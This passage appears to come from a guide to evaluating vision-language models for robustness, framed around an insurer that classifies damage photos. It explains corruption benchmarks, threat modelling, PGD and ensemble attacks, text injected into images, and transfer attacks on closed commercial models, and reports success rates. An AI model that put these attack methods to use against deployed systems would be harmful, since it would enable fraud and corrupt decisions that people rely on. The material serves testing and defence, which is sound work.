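Here A_c is accuracy on the corrupted images, and A₁ and A₀ are again accuracy with and without the image. At 100%, the model is no more accurate with the corrupted image than with no image. With sixfold enlargement, the measure reached 66% on MMBench. On MMMU-Pro, Qwen3-VL-4B slightly exceeded 100% under two corruptions, which the researchers call "truly adversarial", but the excess amounts to fewer than two questions.

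A model that makes better use of the image can also lose more accuracy when the image is corrupted. On MMMU-Pro, the standard Qwen3-VL-8B scored 35.2% and lost at most 9 points to any corruption. The version that reasons before answering scored 50.0% and lost up to 23 points.

### When accuracy stays the same but the answers change

These losses are net of the answers that corruption corrected. On MMBench, low-severity corruption turned 1.8% of answers from right to wrong and 1.1% from wrong to right. In total, 2.9% of answers switched between right and wrong, about four times the average accuracy loss of 0.7 points. If the insurer's model assessed 1,000 photographs, and compression made it fail on 30 it used to get right and succeed on 30 it used to get wrong, its accuracy would stay at 92%, but 30 customers would get a worse answer.

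In *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, Sui, Li and colleagues (2025) built a test set, BENCH-C, to study how image corruption changes models' answers. From a pool of 4,000 multiple-choice questions, they kept 849 with varied content on which three small models changed their answers as the corruption got stronger. They then tested 13 other models under 19 types of corruption at five severities. On average, corruption turned 12.0% of answers from right to wrong and 4.8% from wrong to right. Because they chose questions that were sensitive to corruption, these results don't show how often models fail in ordinary use.

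Their Robustness Alignment Score (RAS) also takes into account the probability that the model gives each option. It uses two quantities:

- C is the gap between the model's confidence and the result. If the top option has probability m, then C = 1 − m when that option is right and C = m when it is wrong.
- S is the entropy of the probabilities, divided by its maximum. It is 0 when one option has all the probability and 1 when every option has the same.

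Writing ΔC and ΔS for the corrupted value minus the clean one, and [x]₊ for x when it is positive and 0 otherwise,

RAS = −ΔC − [ΔC]₊[−ΔS]₊ − [ΔS]₊[−ΔC]₊

The first term rewards a model whose confidence matches the result better after corruption. The second adds a further penalty when the match gets worse and the model becomes more decisive, for example when it becomes confidently wrong. The third reduces the reward when the match improves but the probabilities spread out.

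Suppose the insurer's model chooses among its four repair categories for three photographs, with the remaining probability split equally among the other options:

| Photograph | Clean | Compressed | ΔC | ΔS | RAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | right, 0.90 | right, 0.60 | +0.30 | +0.49 | −0.30 |
| B | right, 0.80 | wrong, 0.90 | +0.70 | −0.21 | −0.84 |
| C | wrong, 0.60 | right, 0.50 | −0.10 | +0.09 | +0.09 |

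Accuracy is two out of three before and after, but the mean RAS is −0.35. The model now gives less support to the right answer for A, is confidently wrong about B and is only narrowly right about C. If a fourth photograph had the same results as C, accuracy would rise from 50% to 75%, but the mean RAS would still be negative, at −0.24.

Sui and colleagues report that mild corruption sometimes raised real models' accuracy while making their probabilities over the options worse. Such gains were exceptions, since all 13 models lost accuracy on average across all the corruptions. Saxena and colleagues saw gains of only 0.1 or 0.2 points on MMBench and acknowledge that these may be noise.

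The hidden weakening of correct answers also looks fairly minor. Answers that stayed right had a mean RAS of −0.02, against −0.71 for those that went from right to wrong. Ranking the 13 models by RAS gives nearly the same order as ranking them by loss of accuracy (rank correlation 0.96). Because RAS measures change, it can rank a poor model above a better one. Emu3-Chat came second on RAS with 31% accuracy on corrupted images. Qwen2.5-VL came last on RAS but had the highest accuracy on those images, at 55%, so the insurer would be better off with it.

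Many commercial models don't provide the probabilities they assign to each answer option. A tester can estimate these by asking the same question repeatedly and counting the answers. In a small check on one model, this gave almost the same RAS (−0.036) as the true probabilities (−0.037). Counting the answers that change in each direction takes less work and needs no probabilities.

### Road scenes

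In *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025) built DriveBench, which has 19,200 video frames and 20,498 question-answer pairs on perception, prediction, planning and explanation. Its 17 settings include clean images, corrupted images and text alone. According to *Robust Driving QA through Metadata-Grounded Context and Task-Specific Prompts* (2025), DriveBench showed that models often give plausible answers that are not based on the image.

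One reason is that "going straight" is the correct answer to about 78.6% of one dataset's multiple-choice questions about a vehicle's behaviour. A model that always gives this answer would score about 78.6% in any weather. Reporting accuracy separately for each correct answer would reveal this habit, because the model would score 100% on "going straight" and zero on everything else, including turns.

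In *VLM-RobustBench*, simulated fog, frost, snow and rain were never among the five most harmful changes for any of the nine main models on MMBench. This is only weak reassurance about driving, because a model can often identify what a picture shows through fog that would hide a distant pedestrian.

### Artefacts in medical scans

Cheng, Ong and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the robustness of vision-language models to medical image artefacts*, asked models to detect brain tumours on MRI scans, disease of the central retina on OCT (a scan that uses light), and COVID-19 or pneumonia on chest X-rays. For each task, they took 100 normal and 100 diseased images and distorted them with noise, motion artefacts, uneven brightness, cropping or rotation. The weak distortions left the images readable, and the researchers intended the strong ones to make grading impossible. The models included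 GPT-4o, two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.2 and two medical models, BiomedCLIP and MedGemma.

| Scan | Mean accuracy, original images | Relative change with weak artefacts | Strong artefacts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRI | 64.5% | −3.3% | 19.4% |
| OCT | 60.2% | −9.1% | 12.8% |
| Chest X-ray | 60.4% | −10.5% | 11.5% |

A relative drop of 10.5% on X-rays is about six percentage points. Guessing would score 50%, so weak artefacts removed more than half of the models' small advantage over chance. Again, some losses were much larger than the average. Weak noise lowered BiomedCLIP's accuracy on X-rays from 76.0% to 46.6%, which is worse than guessing.

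Some artefacts raised accuracy. Weak cropping of MRI scans improved the later Claude version's accuracy by 13.3% in relative terms, to 73.9%, or about 17 more correct images out of 200. The researchers think cropping removed empty background and helped the model focus on the brain. Uneven brightness raised GPT-4o's accuracy on MRI by 8.9%, but GPT-4o may only have refused fewer questions, because the researchers counted refusals as errors. Refusals may also explain why GPT-4o's sensitivity (the share of diseased images it caught) on X-rays with motion artefacts fell from 81% to 33% when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. The researchers found that GPT-4o refused more often with that prompt.

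The low flagging rates are more worrying for decision support than the loss of accuracy, because a doctor who gets no warning has no reason to repeat the scan. The rates varied widely with the type of degradation and the prompt. The earlier Claude version flagged 94.5% of MRI scans with strong noise and none with strong rotation, though a rotated scan is arguably still readable. The later version flagged 63% of MRI scans with strong noise when it could answer freely, but 5% when it had to return only a category. Insurance software that accepts only the four repair categories would suppress such warnings, so an insurer could add "unreadable" as a fifth.

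To check whether the results held for real image faults, Cheng and colleagues also used photographs of the retina that doctors had already graded for quality. Most models were less accurate on the poorer photographs, and MedGemma's accuracy fell by 41% in relative terms. The good and poor photographs were of different eyes, so some of the drop could come from harder cases. MedGemma also flagged 78% of the ungradable photographs, the highest rate in that test. Most of these models date from 2024, so the exact figures are a poor guide to how current models perform.

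### Sharp images where the usual answer is wrong

A model can also fail on a clear image if the subject is rare. In *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney*, Mayer, Kalinowski and colleagues (2025) matched 100 medical images of unusual anatomy, such as two kidneys fused into one or a hand with six fingers, with 100 images of typical anatomy. They asked the same simple questions about both sets, such as how many fingers or kidneys the image shows. Across 25 models, mean accuracy was 71% on typical anatomy and 28% on unusual anatomy.

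| | Typical anatomy | Unusual anatomy | Usual answer given for unusual anatomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three medical students | 91.2% | 83.0% | 11.7% |
| GPT-5 | 79.9% | 43.9% | 49.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81.0% | 40.0% | 50.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 81.1% | 26.0% | 69.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.9% | 25.0% | 71.0% |

The students had little experience of radiology, so their 83% is good evidence that the images were readable. Measures of image quality were also similar for the two groups. The models' errors were mostly in the same direction. For patients with a single fused kidney, the models answered "two" in 96% of cases.

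A model that always gave the usual answer would score almost perfectly on images of typical anatomy, so high accuracy on these images is weak evidence that a model uses the image. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest accuracy on typical anatomy, but it gave the usual answer for 71% of the images of unusual anatomy.

Mayer and colleagues tried several remedies. Accuracy on unusual anatomy rose only from 25.0% with the 2-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL to 25.9% with the 235-billion-parameter version. Changing the amount of reasoning changed accuracy by no more than 4 points in the three models they tried. Warning the model that the image might show a rare case raised accuracy by 4 to 14 points in seven of eight models and lowered it in the other. Leading models answered "unsure" for only 2.5% of the unusual images when given that option. When the prompt falsely suggested that the anatomy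 would be unusual, the models failed on the typical images. A claimant's description of the damage might sway the insurer's model in the same way.

None of this directly shows that patients with unusual anatomy would get worse care. In a small follow-up, three models chose between treatment options and did better on the unusual cases. They seemed to favor the more cautious option whatever the image showed, which was right for unusual anatomy and wrong for typical anatomy. The benchmark is also small, with only a few images for many of its 34 questions.

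An ordinary benchmark would hardly reveal the problem. About one person in 500 has a horseshoe kidney, the most common type of fused kidney. If GPT-5's accuracy were 36 percentage points lower for these patients, its average over all patients would fall by about 0.07 points. A tester has to seek out such cases, pair each with an ordinary one, and report how often the model gives the usual answer. For the insurer, these cases might be photographs of a lightly scratched bumper with a visibly buckled frame behind it.

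### What clean accuracy predicts

A buyer might object that degraded images matter little when choosing between models, because the model that does best on clean images usually does best on degraded ones too. Researchers have often found this pattern in image classifiers, and BENCH-C supports it for VLMs. Spearman's rank correlation, which compares two rankings of n models, is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

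where d is the difference between a model's positions in the two rankings. For the 13 models that Sui and colleagues tested, the correlation between clean accuracy and accuracy on corrupted images is 0.98. It was bound to be fairly high, since both figures come from the same questions and about three quarters of the answers did not change. Still, a buyer who picked the model with the highest clean accuracy would also have picked the best one for corrupted images.

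The correlation depends only on the order of the models. If corruption lowered every model's accuracy by 30 points, the two rankings would be identical and ρ would be 1, even if all the models had become too inaccurate to use. In BENCH-C, the average loss ranged from 4.0 points for Falcon2 to 11.5 for Qwen2.5-VL, and models with higher clean accuracy tended to lose more (rank correlation 0.86). Clean accuracy can therefore help the insurer choose between models, but not judge whether the best of them is good enough for blurred photographs.

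A high correlation over a wide range of models is also a less reliable guide to how close competitors rank. SAIL-VL, Phi-4 and DeepSeek-VL2 were within 2.4 points of each other on clean images. SAIL-VL was the worst of the three on those images but the best under corruption.

On unusual cases, even the models' ranking may differ. Across the 25 models that Mayer and colleagues tested, the rank correlation between accuracy on typical and on unusual anatomy is about zero. With 100 images in each group, chance could hide a modest correlation, but these results give no reason to think that the best model for typical anatomy is a good choice for unusual anatomy. The insurer could reasonably use benchmark scores to shortlist models for blurred photographs, but it would need to compare them directly on unusual damage.

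## Defining the attacker and computing the worst case

Every fault the insurer has tested for so far happens by accident. A claimant who wants a larger payout can instead search for an alteration that makes the model call a dent structural damage. To test for this, the insurer must state what such a claimant could do, then look for the alteration within those limits that causes the worst error.

### Writing the threat model

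Carlini and colleagues argue that without a threat model, a claim of robustness is often either impossible or trivial to refute. If a vendor says only that its model withstands tampering, a critic can refute the claim by painting the photograph black, but the vendor can reply that this isn't the kind of tampering it meant.

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, set out questions that a threat model should answer. For an insurance claim with a submitted photograph, the answers might be:

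| Question | Answer for the insurer |
|---|---|
| Who gains, and from which error? | A claimant or a garage, when the model labels cosmetic damage as structural |
| What do they control? | The photograph, including the angle, the light and any later editing, but not the insurer's prompt |
| What do they know? | The four repair categories, the outcome of earlier claims, and possibly which model the insurer uses |
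| What would go unnoticed? | Anything that looks like an ordinary phone picture to a claims handler who glances at it |
| How often can they try? | Once or twice a year for a claimant, hundreds of times for a garage |

This is a targeted attack because the claimant wants one particular error. In an untargeted attack, any wrong answer will do. The insurer should therefore count how many photographs of cosmetic damage an attack causes the model to relabel as "structural". Robust accuracy over all four categories would also count errors that cost the claimant money.

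The claims handler has never seen the car and has no original to compare with the uploaded picture, so the claimant only needs a picture that looks real. Gilmer and colleagues distinguish this kind of input from an altered one that people can't tell from the original. An intruder who alters a stored hospital scan has less freedom, because a doctor may already have seen the original.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) argues that a convincing threat model should at least let the attacker know the model's architecture and training method and send it queries. By that standard, the insurer should assume that claimants know which model it uses. *The Space of Adversarial Strategies* (2022) points out that white-box attackers, who also have the parameters, represent the worst case. White-box access is realistic if the insurer uses a model that anyone can download. Against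 a closed model, an attacker has to rely on repeated attempts or on transferring attacks developed on another model.

### What the attacker may change

Researchers use several kinds of limit on the attacker, and each represents a different situation.

| Constraint | What the attacker may change | What it represents for the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Per-pixel limit | Every pixel value, by at most ε | A claimant who edits the file and wants it to look untouched |
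| Patch | A small region, by any amount | A logo or pattern pasted into the picture |
| Physical object | Something in front of the camera | A printed sticker on the bumper |
| Added text | Words in the picture | A note that reads "structural damage confirmed", which is an in-image injection |

The per-pixel limit is a bound on the L∞ norm, the largest change to any single value. *Deep Latent Defence* (2019) contrasts it with the L0 norm, which counts how many values change and so suits patches, and the L2 norm, which measures the straight-line distance between two images. None of these norms matches human perception well. For example, a slight rotation changes many pixel values by a large amount but wouldn't matter to a claims handler.

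A sticker on a bumper is harder to design than an edit to an image file because it has to work from several angles and in changing light. But an attack can survive being photographed. *Efficient Key-Based Adversarial Defense for ImageNet by Using Pre-trained Model* (2023) describes an experiment in which researchers photographed an altered image with a smartphone and the photo still fooled a model.

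The per-pixel limit is popular largely because it is convenient. A program can check it exactly, and a limit of 2/255 or 4/255 does not change the correct answer for almost any photograph. Patches and added text can cover the damage shown in a photograph, so they need a separate check that the label is still correct.

### Searching for the most damaging change

For a photograph x with correct answer y, the attacker looks for the change δ that solves

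maximise L(f(x + δ), y) subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i

The loss L is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct answer, so the loss rises as that probability falls. In the targeted attack on the insurer, the attacker would instead minimise the loss for "structural".

Trying every option is hopeless. With a budget of 8/255, each pixel value can take up to 17 settings, and a small colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Attackers therefore use the model's gradient, which gives the effect on the loss of a tiny increase in each pixel value. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the usual method. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) used such worst-case images to train more robust networks, and PGD has since become the standard attack for testing them. It works as follows:

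1. Start from the original photograph or from a random point within the budget.
2. Run the model and compute the gradient of the loss back through the language model, the connector and the image encoder to the pixels. Developers do nearly the same computation in training, but they use it to change the parameters and leave the image alone.
3. Move every pixel value by a small step α in whichever direction raises the loss.
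4. Project the result back into the budget: return any value that has moved by more than ε to the limit, and keep all values within the valid range.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, and keep the most damaging image found.

In symbols, with Π for the projection,

xₜ₊₁ = Π[xₜ + α · sign(∇L(f(xₜ), y))]

Suppose a pixel value starts at 120 on the 0–255 scale, the budget is 8 and the step is 3. If the gradient stays positive, the value goes to 123, then 126, then 129, which the projection reduces to 128. If the gradient then turns negative because other pixels have changed, the value moves back to 125. In an untargeted attack, the method increases the loss, despite the word "descent" in its name. Taking a single step of size ε gives the fast method that Goodfellow and colleagues introduced.

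### Why a noise test can't replace an attack

Goodfellow and colleagues used a linear model to explain how tiny changes can have a large effect. Suppose the insurer's model multiplied each pixel value by a weight and added up the results to get a score, with a higher score favouring "structural" over "cosmetic". An attacker who raises every value with a positive weight by ε, and lowers every value with a negative weight by ε, changes the score by

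ε × m × n

where n is the number of pixel values and m is the average size of a weight, ignoring its sign. With 150,528 values, an average weight size of 0.001 and a budget of 8/255, the change is 0.0314 × 0.001 × 150,528, or about 4.7.

Now suppose that each value moves by the same amount but in a random direction. Most of the effects cancel. If all the weights are the same size, the typical change (one standard deviation) is

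ε × m × √n

which is about 0.012. Both pictures have changed by the same amount per pixel, but the attack moves the score 388 times as far. To have the same typical effect, the random changes would have to be 388 times larger, or about 12 times the full range from black to white.

If "cosmetic" leads by 2 points on a photograph, an attacker can reverse the answer by changing each pixel value by at most 3.4/255. Random changes of 8/255 would reverse it only if their effect were more than 160 standard deviations from the average, so the insurer could repeat its noise test for years without seeing a failure.

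By a rough estimate using the same model, a small visible patch can change the score nearly as much as an almost invisible change to the whole picture. A patch of 50 × 50 pixels covers 5% of the image and contains 7,500 values. If the photograph is mid-grey under the patch, each value can move by 0.5, and the score can change by 3.75.

Real networks are not linear. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that the networks it examined were much less linear in the direction of an attack than in random directions, which contradicts the assumption behind Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation. So the figure of 4.7 is an illustration and doesn't predict how much any VLM's score will move. Non-linearity is also why PGD takes many small steps, since the gradient at the original photograph becomes a poor guide as the image changes.

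### How weak attacks inflate robust accuracy

Testers count an answer as robust when PGD finds no harmful change, even though PGD may have missed one.

The number of steps can greatly affect an attack's success rate. In *Robust CLIP*, Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) tried to make LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open VLM, output exact sentences such as "Sell your stocks", with a budget of 2/255. They used six target texts and 25 images for each. The attack succeeded on 59.3% of the images with 500 steps and on all of them with 10,000. A tester who stopped at 500 would have concluded that about 40% of the images were safe. Success also depended on the target text. With 500 steps, the attack produced an insult on all 25 images but a command to send an email on only 7.

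Running PGD for more steps doesn't help if it gets stuck. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) trace many overestimates of robustness to an unsuitable loss and a fixed step size, which can keep overshooting if it is large or never leave a poor region if it is small. Their Auto-PGD starts with a step of 2ε and checks its progress at intervals. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps have raised the loss, or progress has stalled, it halves the step and restarts from the best image so far.

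The problem with the loss arises when a model is very confident. The gradient of the usual loss shrinks as the probability p of the correct answer approaches 1. Once p is so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient to zero, PGD has no direction to follow and the model looks robust. Croce and Hein's alternative uses the scores z that the model computes before converting them to probabilities:

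−(z_y − z_other) / (z₁ − z₃)

Here z_y is the score of the correct answer, z_other is the highest score among the wrong answers, and z₁ and z₃ are the highest and third-highest scores overall. Multiplying every score by ten makes the model more confident but leaves this ratio unchanged, so a model can't appear robust just because it is more confident.

A search from one starting point may end at a minor peak in the loss. The tester therefore restarts the search from other random points within the budget and counts an answer as robust only if every run fails. If each run had an independent 60% chance of success on a vulnerable photograph, at least one of five runs would find the weakness 99% of the time. In practice the runs are not independent, so the gain is smaller.

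An ensemble applies the same rule to different methods. Croce and Hein's AutoAttack combines four attacks: two versions of Auto-PGD, one for each loss; FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the answer; and Square Attack, which needs no gradients. They ran it on more than 50 image classifiers whose developers had claimed robustness. Robust accuracy was lower than the original papers reported for all but two of the models, and more than 10% lower for 13 of them.

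AutoAttack was built for models that choose from fixed labels, so the insurer could adapt it to the four repair categories. Free-text answers need a different set of attacks. Schlarmann and colleagues first ran 100 steps of Auto-PGD against each of several reference answers, using fast, less precise arithmetic. They then used slower, more precise arithmetic on the questions where this had failed, and also tried to force irrelevant answers such as "Maybe".

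In a comparison on 200 questions, they attacked another open VLM, OpenFlamingo-9B, at 2/255. A single attack from earlier research reduced its accuracy to 6.9%, and the ensemble reduced it to 4.6%. On a version with an encoder trained to resist attacks, the figures were 38.0% and 26.3%. A weak attack can therefore overstate the robustness of a defended model more than that of an undefended one. The ensemble was also faster, averaging about 40 minutes per run instead of five hours, so runtime is a poor measure of an attack's strength. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) add in *AttackBench* that papers often compare attacks using different settings and numbers of calls to the model, which can unfairly favour one attack. A tester should report the settings and the number of calls along with the robust accuracy.

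### White-box results on open models

In *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025) ran an untargeted PGD attack on LLaVA-1.5-13B and Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision. They used 500 questions from VQA v2, a benchmark of short questions about everyday photographs.

| Budget | LLaVA-1.5-13B | Llama 3.2 Vision |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean) | 87.4% | 42.8% |
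| 2/255 | 80.4% | 36.2% |
| 8/255 | 79.0% | 33.0% |
| 16/255 | 76.8% | 36.2% |
| 128/255 | 67.4% | 37.4% |
| 255/255 | 51.4% | 31.4% |

LLaVA had the higher clean accuracy and stayed ahead at every budget in the table. This is weak evidence that LLaVA is the better model, because Meta reports 75.2% for Llama 3.2 Vision on the full benchmark. Fox and colleagues think their prompt format or image processing probably caused most of the difference.

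They suggest that Llama 3.2 Vision may be the more robust model because it lost fewer percentage points at large budgets, but it also had fewer to lose, since its clean accuracy was 42.8%. Llama lost a larger share of its clean accuracy than LLaVA did at 2/255, 8/255 (23% versus 10%) and 16/255.

Llama's results also suggest that the attack was weak. Its accuracy was 32.4% at 4/255 and 37.4% at 128/255, but true robust accuracy can't rise with the budget, because any change that fits within the smaller budget also fits within the larger one. Gilmer and colleagues call this pattern hardness inversion and treat it as a sign that the attack failed to find the worst case. On the same questions, 32.4% is therefore a better estimate of robust accuracy at 128/255 than the reported 37.4%, though it may still be too high.

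The largest budgets provide another check on the attack. At 128/255, an attacker can erase the picture by turning every pixel the same mid-grey. LLaVA still scored 67.4%, so either it can answer about two thirds of the questions without the image, or PGD lowered accuracy less than a uniform grey image would have. Because the correct answer can no longer be recovered from the image at this budget, the result is useful for judging the attack but not the model.

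Fox and colleagues used only 5 attack steps at a limit of 2/255 and 30 at 255/255. At 2/255, each step moved a pixel value by about 0.5/255, so a pixel that started at its original value needed four of the five steps to reach the limit. They also scored answers leniently, counting one as correct if it contained a reference answer or was contained in one, so "snow" would match "no". Some answers that the attack had spoiled may therefore still have counted as correct.

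A stronger attack, Schlarmann and colleagues' ensemble, reduced the accuracy of LLaVA-1.5-7B on VQA v2 from 74.5% to 2.9% at 2/255, and to 0.0% at 4/255. The model was smaller than the one Fox and colleagues tested, and the scoring differed, but both models use the same type of CLIP encoder. The strength of the attack is the most likely reason for most of the gap between 80.4% and 2.9%. An insurer that relied on the weaker test would expect about one in five answers about attacked photographs to be wrong, when nearly all of them might be.

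Llama 3.2 Vision may well also be more vulnerable than its results suggest. Fox and colleagues cite Meta's test of Llama Guard 3 Vision, a filter designed to protect the model from harmful content. In that test, PGD at 8/255 raised the share of harmful content that the filter misclassified from 21% to 70%.

LLaVA-1.5 dates from 2023. *Mind the Spike* (Ngnawé, Pequignot and colleagues, 2026) studied 25 open VLMs with 2 to 72 billion parameters, including newer models from the Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5 families. In ten of the 25, some image vectors develop "spikes", internal values thousands of times larger than normal. A white-box attack with a budget of only 1/255 could create or remove spikes in nine of these ten models, but their yes/no answers stayed the same in 93% to 100% of attempts.

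The attack targeted the spikes, not the answers, so the unchanged answers aren't evidence of robustness. In the linear example, a change that matches one set of weights acts much like random noise on an unrelated set. The result shows that tiny changes can still control what happens inside newer models, but it doesn't measure their robust accuracy. To measure that, a tester needs to attack the answer itself, with many more steps than Fox and colleagues used. *Corrupted but Correct* (2026), for example, sets 500 steps for each of two stages in its attack on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The first stage targets only the image encoder, so an attacker could run it without knowing the insurer's prompt.

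Size alone is unlikely to protect newer models. Fox and colleagues cite earlier tests in which open VLMs did not become more robust with a higher image resolution or a larger language model. In *Position*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe resistance to small pixel changes as a "toy" problem that remains largely unsolved.

### Whether pixel limits describe real attackers

Critics object that few real attackers would restrict themselves to tiny pixel changes. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system whose attackers would need to make imperceptible changes and found no convincing example. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign, for example, can more easily knock the sign over or put a bag over it than design a subtle alteration. The limits also exclude some changes that people would barely notice, such as shifting a whole picture by one pixel, which is a large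 change under any of the usual norms.

A claimant could defraud the insurer by photographing a different car with worse damage, which is the equivalent of knocking over the sign. The model would describe the picture correctly, so even a perfectly robust model would not prevent the fraud. Checking that a photograph shows the insured car may well be a better first investment than testing against PGD.

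There is also little evidence that criminals use gradients. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews attacks that others had presented as real. It finds that academics carried out some of them without malice, and that it is unclear who else would want to. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) reports that Apruzzese and colleagues looked for attackers who compute gradients and could not identify any. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same point about network intrusion detection, and argues that simple changes requiring no knowledge of the model are more practical.

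This evidence applies only partly to images. An intruder's network traffic has to keep working after it is changed, and the intruder usually can't inspect the model that checks it. A claimant can edit pixels freely, and the insurer may be using a model that anyone can download. The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that such attacks are rare, because an invisible change that succeeded would give the insurer no reason to investigate.

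Pixel limits give a measurable lower bound on vulnerability, which is the best reply to the critics. If an attack within 2/255 changes 90% of a model's correct answers, an attacker who can make those changes and others can change at least 90%. The tester can establish this without listing everything a claimant might do. Other researchers can also repeat the test or improve on the attack.

The bound applies only to attackers who could make the tested changes. A claimant who uploads a file can edit every pixel, but one who must take the picture inside the insurer's app may only be able to put a sticker on the car. If the app compresses uploads, the tester should compress the attacked images in the same way before counting failures. A bound from a white-box test also applies only to attackers who have the model's parameters or an altered image made by someone who has them.

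A bad result is therefore more informative than a good one. If the insurer's model fails at 2/255, a claimant with the right software and a copy of the model could change its answers without visibly altering the photograph. If the model withstands a strong attack at 8/255, the insurer still doesn't know how it would respond to a patch, a written note or a slightly rotated picture.

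## Testing models whose internals are hidden

PGD needs the model's gradients, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't release the parameters of their leading models. Neither an insurer that uses one of these models through a programming interface nor a claimant can run PGD on it, but both can still attack it. They can use open models, known as surrogates, to alter a photograph, then test whether the effect carries over, or transfers, to the closed model. They can also put text in the picture, which takes only an image editor or a marker pen.

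### Why an image altered on one model can mislead another

The usual explanation for transfer is that image encoders are similar. Developers train them on similar web pictures with similar objectives, and many VLMs use the same encoder or closely related ones. A change to a picture that moves its vector from "dented door" towards "buckled frame" in one encoder therefore tends to do the same in another.

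In the linear example, even a weak resemblance is enough. Suppose an attacker knows the weights of a surrogate but not those of the insurer's model, and the two models' weights have the same sign for a share a of the pixel values. If all the weights are the same size, an attack computed on the surrogate changes the insurer's score by

ε × m × n × (2a − 1)

If a is 100%, the change in score is the white-box result of 4.7 at a budget of 8/255. If a is 50%, the models are unrelated and the attack does no better than random noise, which typically moves the score by 0.012. At 55%, the change is 0.47, which is a tenth of the white-box figure but 39 times the effect of random noise.

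An attacker whose weights are a poor match for the hidden model's can compensate with a larger perturbation budget. Reversing a 2-point lead takes a budget of 3.4/255 with the right weights, 17/255 if 60% of the weights' signs agree, and 34/255 if 55% do.

Commercial models show a similar pattern, though the linear example can't predict the actual success rates. In *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026) used three versions of CLIP to alter photographs so that other models would describe a different picture. Across three commercial models, the average success rate was 4.0% at 4/255, 28.3% at 8/255 and 60.0% at 16/255. By comparison, the white-box attack on LLaVA-1.5-7B made nearly every answer wrong at 2/255, although any wrong answer counted as a success there and LLaVA is a much older model.

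A change computed on a single encoder may exploit a quirk that no other encoder has, while one that works on several encoders at once is more likely to rely on features they share. When Yuan and colleagues used one version of CLIP instead of three, the success rate at 16/255 fell from 44.5% to 6.0% on GPT-5.4, from 76.8% to 23.0% on Claude Opus 4.6, and from 50.8% to 14.0% on Gemini 3 Flash.

Differences between encoders also limit how well attacks transfer. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) shows that ten encoders focus on noticeably different parts of the same picture. An attacker who concentrates changes on the parts the surrogate focuses on may therefore alter parts that the commercial model mostly ignores. The paper's method avoids this by covering parts of the image and using a model's replies to find out which parts affect its output. The method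 can query either the commercial model or an open stand-in. A garage that submits hundreds of claims might learn something similar from the insurer's decisions, while a driver with one claim could not.

The companies don't disclose which encoders their models use, so outsiders can't confirm that shared encoders explain why an attack transfers to a particular model. A failed attack is also weak evidence that a model is robust, because it may only mean that the tester chose unsuitable surrogates.

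### The tests of August 2026

Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, tested five commercial models in August 2026. Their procedure was as follows:

1. They paired 1,000 source photographs, resized to 224 × 224 pixels, with 1,000 randomly chosen target photographs.
2. They altered each source photograph, within a budget of 16/255, so that five open surrogates would represent it more like its target. Three of the surrogates were versions of CLIP.
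3. They asked each commercial model to describe the altered photograph and the target in no more than 25 words each.
4. They asked GPT-4o to rate the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1, and counted a score of 0.5 or more as a success.

This attack is targeted, and its attack success rate (ASR) is the share of all 1,000 pairs on which it succeeded. The table also gives the better result from two earlier attacks run on the same pairs.

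| Model | ASR, new attack | ASR, better of two earlier attacks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 55.7% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 59.6% | 29.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.4% | 32.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.6% | 68.3% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 81.2% | 71.3% |

With 1,000 pairs, the sampling error is about plus or minus three percentage points, but the choice of attack affects the results far more. Under the earlier attacks, GPT-5.6 Sol appeared less than half as vulnerable as Claude Opus 5, but the new attack reduced the gap to 14 points. The remaining gap may exist only because Claude's encoder is more similar to the surrogates than GPT's is. A better choice of surrogates could close or reverse it.

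Newer versions of the models were not much safer. On the same pairs, the attack's success rate was 69.6% on GPT-5.5 and 8 points lower on GPT-5.6 Sol. It was 82.2% on Claude Opus 4.8 and 7 points lower on Claude Opus 5, but it rose from 77.6% on Gemini 3.5 Flash to almost 4 points higher on Gemini 3.7 Flash. Extra reasoning didn't help much either in the tests by Yuan and colleagues. Their attack succeeded on 46.1% of pairs when GPT-5.4 reasoned before answering and 44.5% when it didn't. They suggest that the attack corrupts what the model perceives, which later reasoning can't repair.

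The two groups' results also agree well where they overlap. Both ran an earlier attack, M-Attack-V2, on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Jia and colleagues found success rates of 38.3% and 63.0% respectively, and Yuan and colleagues found 37.9% and 62.9%. The groups used different surrogates and slightly different prompts, so such close agreement is partly luck, but a mistake by one group is unlikely to have produced the basic result.

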